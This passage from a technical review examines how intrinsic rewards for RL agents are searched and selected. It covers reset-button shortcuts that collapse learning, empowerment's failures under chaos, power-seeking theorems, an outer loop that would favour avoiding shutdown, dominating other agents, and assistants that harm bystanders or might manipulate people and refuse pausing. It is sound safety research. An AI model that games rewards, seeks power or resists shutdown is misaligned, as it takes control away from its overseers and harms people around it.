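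The combining rule makes the transfer results harder to interpret. It reduces the weight of the program's reward over the agent's lifetime, which compensates for a reward that doesn't fade by itself. The tests don't show what FAST does over 500,000 steps without that reduction. Alet and colleagues also developed the rule in lunar lander, using that task's own reward, so lunar lander was not entirely new to the system.

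### Why no degenerate reward turned up

The closest thing to a degenerate reward in these results is a program that scored high on coverage but didn't help in lunar lander or acrobot. Fewer than 10% of the high scorers failed this way in either environment, perhaps a dozen programs. The paper doesn't examine them, and with two runs each, some may have failed by chance.

The search may have been too small to find degenerate rewards. It tried eight times as many candidates as Singh and colleagues' first experiment, but half as many as their second. It also never produced variations on its winners, so it could not develop a flaw further in each round. Still, if one program in a thousand had been degenerate, a random sample of 26,000 would have contained about 26 of them, so the size of the search explains the result only if such programs were very rare.

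Limiting programs to seven general-purpose operations rules out some tricks, such as singling out one corner of one room and rewarding the agent for staying there. Other searches allow much more. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) describe a search where language models write rewards as Python functions with access to information about the environment. But short programs can still have the noisy TV problem, since Alet and colleagues show that their language can express a reward for prediction errors.

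However, the grid world, as they describe it, contains a room to move through but no source of random images, such as a noisy TV, for an agent to get stuck on. A program that would send an agent to a noisy TV therefore looks like any other good curiosity program there.

The choice of score probably mattered most. The screen and the keypad in the earlier example raise observation entropy, but neither increases the number of cells visited. If the grid world had contained a screen, any program that kept agents in front of it would not have been selected. Turning the camera also raised the random agent's entropy in Minecraft, whereas Alet and colleagues' agents gained nothing by turning on the spot.

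This protection came from the designers, who knew that position mattered in this room and could read it from the simulator. A language model on the web has no cells to count. If the designers had counted distinct pages instead, the Qwen model that left its test site for the real Reddit would have earned credit for every new page.

A well-chosen score can keep bad programs from winning during the search, but it cannot ensure that the winners behave well in a world with a screen, because the outer loop evaluates them only in a world without one. Nobody tested FAST in a world with a screen. Two papers from 2026 do test bounded intrinsic rewards against an easy source of reward, a button.

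### A bounded reward and a reset button

Keramati and Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define primary rewards as outcomes that fulfil physiological needs. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave simulated agents a reward of this type, with needs to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need h is a number between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows slightly at each step and falls when the matching event happens. The sum of the squared needs is the drive D, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

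r = D(before the step) − D(after the step)

In the sum of these rewards over an episode, every intermediate value of D appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only D(start) − D(end) remains. D can't fall below zero, so the total is at most D(start), which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Metoyer proves that the same limit holds if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

A limit like this could make an agent safer. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* argues that objectives an agent can satisfy are likely to be much safer than objectives it must maximise, because an agent that can easily satisfy its objective has less incentive to seek power.

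Metoyer's main task was DoorKey, in which the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns up to 1, in addition to the reward for relieving needs. Some agents also had a reset button, an action that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start of the episode earns the full 0.75. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button and in 2 with it. In a second task, KeyCorridorS3R1, the button reduced successes from 20 of 20 to none.

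Yet the best policy for this reward function would have solved the task. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 sampled room layouts for DoorKey, Metoyer found a route that included one or two presses, reached the goal and earned at least 1.46. Training didn't find the best policy, and the trained agents earned about 0.7.

The agents kept choosing actions almost at random and did not press the button obsessively. Depending on the setting, they pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent that picks among its seven actions at random. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that near-random behaviour presses the button often enough to keep the needs low, and so collects almost all of the available relief. The frequent rewards from the button may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

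In one setting, all 20 runs solved DoorKey when the agent had needs but no button, 11 did with the task reward alone, and 1 did with needs and a button. With the button, the intrinsic reward that had helped most did worse than no intrinsic reward.

Even without a button, nearly all agents in DoorKey fell into repeatedly picking up and dropping the key when needs grew very quickly. This kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum, so the agents lost reward overall. No agent did this when needs grew slowly. In KeyCorridorS3R1, repeated pick-ups appeared early in training, but agents almost always abandoned them.

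### A search over drives

Metoyer designed those needs by hand. The follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), asks whether a search would find something more robust. Its candidates have four needs, for seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need has a weight between −1 and 1, an amount by which an event relieves it, and a rate at which it refills. A candidate is therefore a list of 12 numbers. The drive is now a weighted sum,

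V = Σ w h²

where w is the weight of each need h, and the reward is again the reduction at each step.

This search uses the agent's average success rate over all of training on two tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, as its fitness, rather than an intrinsic score. The study therefore can't show what happens when an outer loop selects for coverage or empowerment. It does show what can happen when an agent trains on an intrinsic reward that was selected in a different environment, a risk that doesn't depend on which fitness is used.

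Metoyer ran two searches of 120 candidates each, with three training runs per task for every candidate. One search drew candidates at random, and the other used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) explains that such methods draw candidates around a central point, evaluate them and move the centre towards the best. CMA-ES also adapts how widely and in which directions it spreads the next candidates.

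The three best candidates from each search then had ten fresh runs per task. The average fitness of the CMA-ES finalists fell from 0.69 to 0.56, while that of the random-search finalists rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The fall looks like a regressional Goodhart effect, but that wouldn't explain the rise, and Metoyer notes that the fresh runs used different random starting points for the two groups. Either way, a score from three runs per task was too noisy to rank the finalists correctly.

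Metoyer kept the best retested candidate from each search. The CMA-ES winner rewards the first pick-up, the first drop and the first door or box of each episode, and only its need for new views refills. The final evaluation trained 20 new agents on each reward and included KeyCorridorS3R2, a task that played no part in the search. These are average success rates over training:

| Reward added to the task's own | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridorS3R2 (new) |
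|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bonus for new views | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Random-search winner | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| CMA-ES winner | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Hand-written needs | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Both searched rewards helped on all three tasks. On the new task, the CMA-ES winner did better than the other general-purpose rewards, but it solved the task in only 4 runs, while the hand-written reward solved it in all 20. The hand-written reward had an advantage there because its designer had built in which events mattered. It counted only keys as pick-ups and only the locked door as a door. On UnlockPickup, where it counted any object and any door, it did far worse than the searched rewards.

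Metoyer's explanation for the gap on the new task is plausible but untested. KeyCorridorS3R2 has several closed doors, and the CMA-ES winner rewards the agent only for the first one it opens. The agent may have already received that reward by the time it reaches the locked door. Both tasks in the search involved a short sequence with a key and a door, so a single reward was enough.

### What the button did to the searched reward

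Metoyer then retrained agents on the CMA-ES winner in DoorKey, with and without the reset button. Pressing the button at the start of an episode gives a reward equal to the whole initial drive, which is 0.64 for this reward program. Because this number is positive, Metoyer predicted that learning would collapse. The rule behind this prediction was committed to a public repository before the search began.

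The average success rate did collapse, from 0.83 to 0.14, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4. Agents trained on the task reward alone had averaged 0.29, though in a separate set of runs. As in the earlier paper, an intrinsic reward with a button was worse than no intrinsic reward.

The agents pressed the button on 10.3% of steps over all of training and on 7.9% in the final tenth, again less often than random choice would. Because failed episodes are long, this still came to about 52 presses per episode overall. They earned an average of 0.637 per episode from their needs, out of a maximum of 0.640, while agents without the button earned 0.592. Anyone who monitored only this reward would have thought the agents with the button were doing slightly better.

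The search could not select against this failure, because no candidate trained with a button. Positive weights also seem to have made rewards useful. Candidates with a positive weight on opening doors and boxes had an average fitness of 0.35, against 0.08 for those with a negative weight, and the pattern was similar for pick-ups. But setting a need with a positive weight to zero earns a reward, so the same weights also reward pressing the button. The search space also contained candidates whose weights add up to less than zero, for which the first press of the button would have reduced reward, but the search environments did not favour them for that reason.

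Adding the button to the search environments would probably have exposed the problem, because fitness was measured by task success, which collapsed. An intrinsic score might have missed it. In the earlier paper, DoorKey agents with a button wandered for more than 600 steps per episode, while successful agents reached the goal in about 20. If the outer loop counted distinct views per episode, the wandering agents could easily score higher. One-step empowerment might not reveal the failure either, since random play had the highest empowerment in Breakout. Neither of Metoyer's papers calculated these scores, so this is a conjecture, but it would be easy to check with the agents already trained.

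### Putting a price on the button

The search paper tests no repairs. In the earlier paper, Metoyer tested one on the hand-written reward by penalising the agent for each press.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved DoorKey | Average success over training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.82 |
| No button | 20 of 20 | 0.90 |

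In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011, which lies between the penalty that failed and the lowest one that worked. Metoyer had expected a penalty of 0.1 to fail too, with only about 3 of 20 runs solved, so the repair worked better than predicted. Agents still learned more slowly than they did without a button.

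Changing the learning algorithm was less successful. Metoyer switched off advantage normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience and might have let the button's rewards dominate. After this change, no run with a button solved DoorKey, but neither did any run on the task reward alone, so the test can't show whether normalisation contributes to the collapse.

A penalty works only if the designer knows which action is the shortcut. The search paper's advice has the same limitation. Metoyer recommends that the environments used for selection include anticipated exploits and tasks that differ more in structure. That would have helped with the button, but not with an exploit nobody had thought of.

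### Why one search broke and the other did not

| | Alet and colleagues | Metoyer |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 26,000 programs of up to seven operations | 240 lists of 12 numbers |
| Fitness | distinct cells visited | success at two tasks |
| Search environment | a room with no known shortcut | two tasks with no reset button |
| Later tests | four other environments, with no deliberate shortcut | one new task, then DoorKey with a reset button |

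Metoyer's search was about a hundred times smaller, used simpler candidates, and scored them by success at the tasks themselves, which is harder to inflate than any measure of coverage. The reward it selected still failed. A small search, short programs and a sound score may explain why no degenerate reward won in the grid world, but they don't prevent the selected reward from failing when a shortcut appears later.

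Good transfer is weak evidence that a reward program resists shortcuts. In the later tests, Alet and colleagues changed the agent's body, its observations and the length of its life, and their programs still performed well. But none of these changes deliberately gave the agent an easy way to collect the program's reward. Metoyer's reward also passed an ordinary transfer test, on KeyCorridorS3R2, and failed only when a single extra action made the reward easy to collect.

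Metoyer's evidence is also limited. It comes from one learning algorithm and small grid tasks, only one searched reward was tested with the button, and the button was always available and pressing it carried no penalty. FAST has no needs to reset, so its failures would look different. A comparable test would put a screen in the grid world and retrain agents on the 16 winning programs. One could then repeat the search using image entropy instead of the number of cells as the fitness, and see whether the same programs still win.

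## Selecting rewards for empowerment: unstable dynamics and control over others

Alet and colleagues ranked reward programs by the number of cells their agents visited. If an outer loop ranked them by empowerment instead, the mathematics of control suggests that some winners would train policies that bring their surroundings into an unstable state, where tiny actions have large effects. Others would train policies that gather resources and restrict what other agents can do. Either behaviour can be useful, so it is hard to tell from the score when it has stopped being useful.

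### Empowerment as sensitivity to action

The maximum in the definition of empowerment runs over all ways of choosing actions, which usually makes it impractical to calculate. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, derived a manageable formula for agents whose actions are weak compared with the other forces at work. They first predict where the system would go if the agent did nothing, then calculate how much a small push at each moment would shift the later states. Small pushes have roughly proportional effects, so actions and outcomes form a linear Gaussian channel. This is a standard model of communication in which the receiver gets an amplified signal plus normally distributed noise. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

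max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), where the σᵢ add up to P

Each i is a separate direction in which pushes can move the outcome. The number ρᵢ is how strongly the outcome responds in that direction, relative to the noise, and σᵢ is the control power spent on it. P is the total power available. (Replacing ln with log₂ gives the answer in bits.)

The maximum now runs only over ways to divide P. The best division gives most of the power to the directions with the strongest response and none to the weakest. If P is 1 and three directions have ρ of 4, 1 and 0.5, they should get 0.875, 0.125 and 0, and the capacity is 1.17 bits.

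With P fixed, an agent can raise its empowerment only by moving to where the system responds more strongly to the same push. Tiomkin and colleagues connect this to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small differences grow. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance d apart and are about d·e^(λt) apart after time t, then λ is the Lyapunov exponent. It is negative for a ball settling in a bowl, where differences die out. A system that has a positive exponent but stays within bounds is chaotic, like the weather. Tiomkin and colleagues define control Lyapunov exponents, which count only the differences that an agent's actions can create. Over a long horizon, a higher control Lyapunov exponent means more empowerment.

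### Balancing without a reward

Sensitivity was useful in their experiments. The first used a pendulum whose motor had to swing it back and forth to build up enough energy to reach the top. At each moment, the controller used the equations of motion to calculate empowerment over the next half second and applied the torque that would increase it most. The controller had not been given the upright position as a goal, but after about 13 seconds the pendulum stood upright, and very small torques kept it there. The same method balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and a pole on a moving cart.

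A pendulum's most empowered position is the top, because gravity amplifies a small push there but pulls the pendulum back at the bottom. If the pendulum is one metre long, a brief push at the top moves it about 2.3 times as far in half a second as the same push at the bottom. After two seconds, the displacement from the top is more than 260 times the largest displacement the push causes at the bottom, provided the push is small enough that the pendulum is still near the top.

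This controller used empowerment to choose its actions, while an outer loop would use it only to score trained policies. The result still shows which policies would score well. A reward function for keeping the pendulum upright, which an engineer might have written by hand, trains a policy that spends its time in states with high empowerment, so an outer loop would probably keep the function.

### A number that doubles

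Instability can also produce a high score with nothing useful behind it. Suppose that the state of a system is a single number, and every step multiplies it by g. The agent acts once, by adding an amount with variance P during the first step, and then waits. By step T, the system has multiplied that amount by g a total of T − 1 times. If the only noise is in the final measurement, with variance s², empowerment is

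½ log₂(1 + g^(2(T−1)) · P/s²)

With g = 2, T = 11 and P = s², this is about 10 bits, as much as the keypad provides. Each further step adds another bit, without limit, although the agent does nothing after its first action.

Now suppose that noise with variance q also enters at every step. The system amplifies the noise from the first step exactly as much as it amplifies the action, and later noise adds to the total. The accumulated noise has variance q(1 + g² + … + g^(2(T−1))). When g is greater than 1, dividing the action's variance by this sum shows that empowerment levels off at

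½ log₂(1 + (1 − 1/g²) · P/q)

For g = 2 and P = q, the limit is about 0.4 bits, no matter how long the horizon is. The table gives the empowerment in bits at T = 11, with measurement noise of variance P in every case.

| Multiplier g | No noise during the steps | Noise of variance P/1,000,000 per step | Noise of variance P per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
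| 2 | 10.00 | 9.37 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 20.00 | 9.92 | 0.48 |

Instability therefore raises empowerment far more in a nearly noise-free simulator than in a noisy world. A larger multiplier still scores higher under noise, but noise limits how much instability can add. In the last column, no multiplier can provide more than half a bit. A policy that could reach 16 different cells, worth 4 bits, would therefore score much higher than the doubling system there, although the doubling system scores higher without noise.

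Many simulators are close to the noise-free case. Even if rounding errors of one part in 10¹⁶ count as noise, the limit is about 53 bits. Tiomkin and colleagues note that noise in the dynamics passes through the same amplification as the control signal, so comparing states requires including measurement noise. This is reasonable for finding the most sensitive state of a pendulum. But using the formula to rank reward functions would also require realistic noise at every step, or chaos could dominate the ranking.

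### Making outcomes differ and choosing among them

In the doubling example, somebody would notice the state growing without limit. A chaotic system is harder to notice because its state can stay bounded. For example, suppose a marker sits on a circular track of length 1. At every step, a mechanism doubles the marker's distance from the starting line and drops any complete lap, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. Before the first doubling, a robot may nudge the marker once, by any whole number of units from 0 to 1,023, where each unit is 1/2²⁰. The largest nudge is less than a thousandth of the track. After ten doublings, however, the 1,024 possible nudges lead to 1,024 evenly spaced positions around the whole track, so the robot's empowerment is 10 bits.

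To put the marker at a chosen position, the robot would have to know the marker's starting position to within about one two-millionth of the track. Suppose the robot's sensor reports only which of 1,024 equal segments the marker is in. Ten doublings stretch one segment to the length of the whole track, so given the sensor reading, every final position is equally likely whichever nudge the robot picks. Its choice of nudge affects where the marker ends up, but it can't use that choice to steer the marker to a particular position. Its empowerment is still 10 bits, because Emp(s) is calculated from the simulator's true state s, which the robot can't observe precisely.

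One remedy is to calculate empowerment from what the agent observes instead of from the true state. The robot then scores 0 bits. Both correlation studies did this, one with a shrunken image and the other with text, so they had some protection against chaos.

Besides the problem of observation, an agent may not know which actions lead where. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) illustrates this with a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. In the formal version, an agent first chooses between two branches. One leads to two final states, each easy to reach. The other leads to three, but two of these each require one particular action out of 10^(10¹⁰). Empowerment depends on the number of final states, so it is 1 bit for the first branch and 1.58 bits for the second. Yet an agent that cannot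 find the two rare actions will end up in the same final state every time it takes the second branch.

Turner and colleagues use their own measure, POWER, which is roughly the average reward an agent could collect from a state across many possible reward functions. The standard version assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, so it has the same problem. They therefore add a version that uses the best policy the agent knows. If the reward for each final state is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this version gives the lottery agent 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 when it can reach any of the three easy states, and 5/6 only when it can reach any of the five.

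Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build a similar limit into a measure of how much power a person has:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

Here g is a possible goal, and V(g) is the probability that the person reaches it, given what they know and how well they plan. Setting ζ above 1 penalises unreliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. If ζ is 2, a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible results in total, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

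On the circular track, with each of the 1,024 final positions as a possible goal, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Robot that knows the exact start | Robot that knows only the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, from the true state | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Empowerment, from the robot's observation | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| W with ζ = 1 | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| W with ζ = 2 | 10 bits | −10 bits |

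Measuring steering takes more compute because it requires a list of goals and a policy that can pursue any of them. A policy trained on a single reward function pursues only one objective, so an outer loop would have to retrain each candidate on a sample of goals before scoring it.

### Why empowerment might resist Goodhart effects

Defenders of empowerment can accept all this and blame crude estimators and unrealistic simulators. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that true empowerment resists Goodhart effects better than any alternative. His argument starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals call for the same means. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if it survives, learns, and gains wealth and influence.

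With most measures, stronger optimisation makes Goodhart effects worse. Cannell claims that empowerment behaves differently, because the further ahead an agent plans, the more the best plans for different goals converge on gaining power, which is what empowerment measures. If so, maximising empowerment is close to the best plan for nearly any goal, including goals nobody has specified.

This is a serious argument for using empowerment as a fitness measure when nobody has chosen the tasks yet. A score that favours what most tasks require may be the best substitute for a true reward. Cannell also cites experiments in which empowerment led agents to use keys, escape predators and learn to walk.

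Cannell discusses several ways the original formula can fail. In a text world, an echo command gives an agent nearly complete control over its next observation, and a mirror does much the same in a three-dimensional world. Measuring control over states instead of observations helps with both. A harder case resembles the lottery, in that some sequence of keystrokes would give any internet user control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so the formula counts that wealth as already within reach. Cannell expects advanced AI to overcome such problems because it will need a realistic model of its own abilities anyway. That may be true of an AI that estimates its own empowerment, but an outer loop uses whatever estimator its designers wrote, and better policies don't improve that estimator.

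### What the power-seeking theorems add

Turner and colleagues give the first premise of Cannell's argument some mathematical support. They consider every way of shuffling a reward function's values among the states of an environment. In environments with certain symmetries, at least half of these shuffles make it optimal to keep more options open. For an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, this usually means avoiding shutdown, because a shut-down agent cannot reach any other state.

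In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) describe an example environment with four states in which the agent can remain forever, one of which represents shutdown. They prove that avoiding shutdown is optimal there for at least three-quarters of the shuffles of any reward function, roughly because a shuffle has only one chance in four of placing the highest value on the shutdown state. In Pac-Man, which has many more possible outcomes, they suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

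The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, and they count every shuffle of a reward function equally, although designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. They are also about POWER, which can differ from empowerment. Turner and colleagues describe two states with the same empowerment at every horizon, even though one gives the agent more control over its route.

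Even POWER is not always a means to most goals. In another of their examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, yet north-east is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. Going north keeps an extra final state within reach, but it is a detour for an agent that doesn't want that state. So an agent that always seeks power can act against most goals, contrary to the claim of convergence.

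For an outer loop, the theorems may matter less than the score itself. A shut-down agent has one possible future, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Suppose a policy averages 4 bits while running, but an operator switches it off halfway through the episode. If fitness is average empowerment over the episode, the policy scores 2 bits, while one that prevents the shutdown scores 4. The outer loop would select directly for shutdown avoidance, even if most reward functions gave no incentive for it. This requires only that the search environment contains an off switch and that policies can affect its use.

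Cannell accepts that this is dangerous. An AI that maximises only its own empowerment, Cannell writes, "does not love or hate us, but simply does not care". Cannell proposes maximising people's empowerment instead. The argument about Goodhart effects therefore gives little support to the usual intrinsic score, which measures the trained policy's own empowerment. If that score captures what most goals require, selecting for it produces agents that are good at acquiring power for themselves.

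### When agents share a world

An agent can raise its empowerment by restraining other agents that could interfere with its control. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes research in which several agents each maximised its own empowerment. In some settings all of them reached high empowerment, while in others one agent could gain only at another's expense.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the weak-control formula to such settings by treating other agents' actions as noise. Suppose an agent's actions have variance 15 and the measurement noise has variance 1. Alone, the agent has ½ log₂(1 + 15/1) = 2 bits of empowerment. If an equally strong agent disturbs the same outcome, the noise variance rises to 16 and the first agent's empowerment falls to ½ log₂(1 + 15/16), or about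 0.48 bits. The first agent could regain its 2 bits by immobilising the other.

Shah and colleagues tested the formula on two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon, each with its own motor. Each controller maximised its own empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to stand upright and hold the weaker one down through the tendon. When the motors were similarly strong, both pendulums could stand up together, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. An outer loop that scored one pendulum's policy would therefore select for domination wherever the motor allowed it.

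The outcome depended on whose empowerment a controller maximised. When one controller maximised the other's empowerment, the other pendulum stood up with motors otherwise too weak to lift it. In a simulated flock of 100 agents, all but one maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader gained empowerment and flew against the flock, while the others aligned with each other and gave up their freedom of direction.

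### Assistants that empower people

Several researchers have built assistants on this principle. It appeals to them because the assistant doesn't have to guess what a person wants, so it can't guess wrong. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added a measure of human empowerment to the assistant's training, which they describe as the first successful use of the idea with real human users. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues, whose theorem Song and colleagues adapted, developed a method that scales to more complex environments.

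The choice of estimator also matters. According to Heitzig and Potham, *AvE* replaces empowerment with the variance of the final states that random actions lead to. That variance would be high even where events were random and the person's actions made no difference.

A short planning horizon can also cause trouble. Cannell describes a grid-world experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which the assistant maximised the number of states another agent could reach. An assistant that planned far enough ahead opened a door and moved out of the way, so that the other agent could collect a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a short horizon, the assistant blocked the tunnel, because the other agent could reach few states from inside it.

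Commenters on Cannell's post raise a more basic objection. People gain power partly in order to use it, but an AI that maximised someone's empowerment would push that person to accumulate resources and never spend them. It might also brainwash the person into being hungrier for power, since that could make them more powerful later. The commenter who gives the brainwashing example adds that the values least connected to power are the ones that decide whether the future is worth having.

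Cannell concedes that empowerment favours saving over spending, and suggests using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. As for brainwashing, Cannell thinks a very capable AI could create wealth for people more effectively than by changing them. This reply works only while changing people is less efficient, and the empowerment score doesn't count the change as a loss.

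The objection identifies an extremal Goodhart effect. While people lack the means to do what they want, more empowerment brings them closer to doing it. Once they have enough, they may have to choose between gaining more options and using the ones they have, and gaining more always scores higher. Cannell's convergence holds before that point, which may be a long way off for an early AI system but much closer in a small simulated world.

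### Bystanders

An assistant that empowers one person can take power from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 5-by-5 grids that contained a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked to goals that kept reappearing in new places, and boxes could block their way. The assistant trained either to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander.

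Yang and colleagues say that the assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acts at random would. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment: user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
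| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. Some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Others built a narrow passage and stayed in it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it would not have helped the user.

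These results are better for empowerment than the paper's title suggests. The definition counts any loss, so an assistant that helped and harmed bystanders equally often would score about 50%. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment scored near or below that. They also did less harm than goal-inferring assistants in every row, although the difference was statistically significant only in the last two.

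The 27% in the last row may depend on how Yang and colleagues calculated empowerment. They suggest that the assistant had little reason to freeze the bystander because the calculation assumed the bystander would move at random. But in the formula from Shah and colleagues, another agent's movements are noise, and stopping them raises the score. An outer loop that measured the user's actual control in recorded episodes might therefore favour freezing. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

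Yang and colleagues tried to stop the assistant from disempowering the bystander by having it maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

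### Counting everyone's power

Adding up empowerment still allows one person to have nearly all of it. Heitzig and Potham instead propose that an AI system should maximise

U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η

where the sum runs over all the people affected, W is each person's power in bits, and ξ and η are constants of at least 1. When ξ = 1, a person with no power adds 1 to the sum, and a person with 10 bits adds about 0.001. Two people with 1 bit each add 1 in total, which is slightly better than 1.001 for one person with 10 bits and another with none. A system that maximised U would therefore rarely take someone's last bit of power to give more to someone else. Heitzig and Potham also have the system maximise U only softly, meaning that it favours better actions without always taking the best one, to reduce the risks of over-optimisation.

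This measure addresses several of the failures above. It gives no credit for chaos that people cannot control, and it counts bystanders. However, it needs a simulator that contains people, and assumptions about their possible goals, their habits, how well they plan and what they expect of each other. Intrinsic scores were originally attractive because they required none of this.

Some incentives to seek power remain. A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), predicts that a system with this kind of objective might manipulate people's beliefs, widen the gap in power between individual people and AI systems, and sometimes refuse to be paused. It can refuse even though the objective gives no weight to the system's own power, because a paused system can't help anyone.

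## Skill discovery and trivial diversity

Skill discovery trains a set of policies, called skills, that lead to different states, in the hope that some will be useful for later tasks. Many methods score the set by the mutual information between the skill in use and the states the agent visits. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, interpret this score as the empowerment of an agent whose actions are the skills. The score rises when skills become easier to tell apart, whether or not their differences are useful.

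### One classifier, many rewards

The method that Eysenbach and colleagues introduced is known as DIAYN, after the paper's title. A classifier network looks at a state s and estimates the probability q(z|s) that the agent is running skill z. This gives every skill its own reward function:

r_z(s) = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of picking skill z. Training repeats five steps:

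1. Pick a skill z at random, each with equal probability, and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Run the policy, which receives both the state and z as input.
3. At each step, compute q(z|s) and give the agent the reward r_z(s).
4. Update the policy to increase this reward, plus a small bonus for acting randomly.
5. Update the classifier to identify the skill more accurately from the states visited.

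With four skills, p(z) is 1/4. If the classifier gives the right skill a probability of 1, the agent's reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. The reward is zero in a state where the classifier gives all four skills equal probability, and −2.3 bits if it gives the right skill a probability of only 0.05. Each skill therefore moves towards states that the other skills rarely visit. This makes the skills easier for the classifier to distinguish, which changes the rewards again.

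The classifier is a reward generator, since it turns each value of z into a reward function. Each update to DIAYN's classifier changes the whole family of rewards, whereas the program searches use an outer loop to discard losing candidates. The average reward is a lower bound on I(S;Z), the mutual information between states and skills, so the policy trains almost directly on the intrinsic score. Because the reward and the score can differ little, the most likely cause of useless skills in DIAYN is the score itself.

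An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, also learned how often to pick each skill. Eysenbach and colleagues found that it soon picked only a handful, because it picked the already more diverse skills more often and so trained them more. DIAYN avoids this by picking every skill with equal probability.

### A perfect score for four short steps

Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) show in *CIC* that skills can get the maximum score while covering very little of the environment. An agent on a 10 by 10 grid has four skills, and each takes it to a different adjacent cell. The cell identifies the skill, so the mutual information between them is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. This is the maximum for four skills, yet the agent reaches only 4 of the 100 cells. The score would be the same if the skills led to the four corners.

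*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, set in a maze. In one set of four skills, each skill stays in a single cell. In the other, each skill divides its time equally between two cells of its own. Both sets get the same intrinsic score, although the second covers twice as many cells. The table also includes a case in which each skill spreads its time evenly over its own quarter of the 10-by-10 grid.

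| What the four skills do | Cells reached | Entropy over all skills | Entropy within one skill | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to adjacent cells | 4 | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Go to the corners | 4 | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Use two cells each | 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Wander over a quarter each | 100 | 6.6 bits | 4.6 bits | 2 bits |

Coverage would favour the last row. Mutual information subtracts the variety within each skill, which cancels the advantage.

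A third example, from *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2020), is a hypothetical four-legged robot that lifts a limb to 9 cm under one skill and 10 cm under another. A classifier could identify the skill from the limb's height, but a person watching would see the same walk twice. The paper's simulated robot did something similar, with several skills producing the same clockwise turn even though training had rewarded mutual information.

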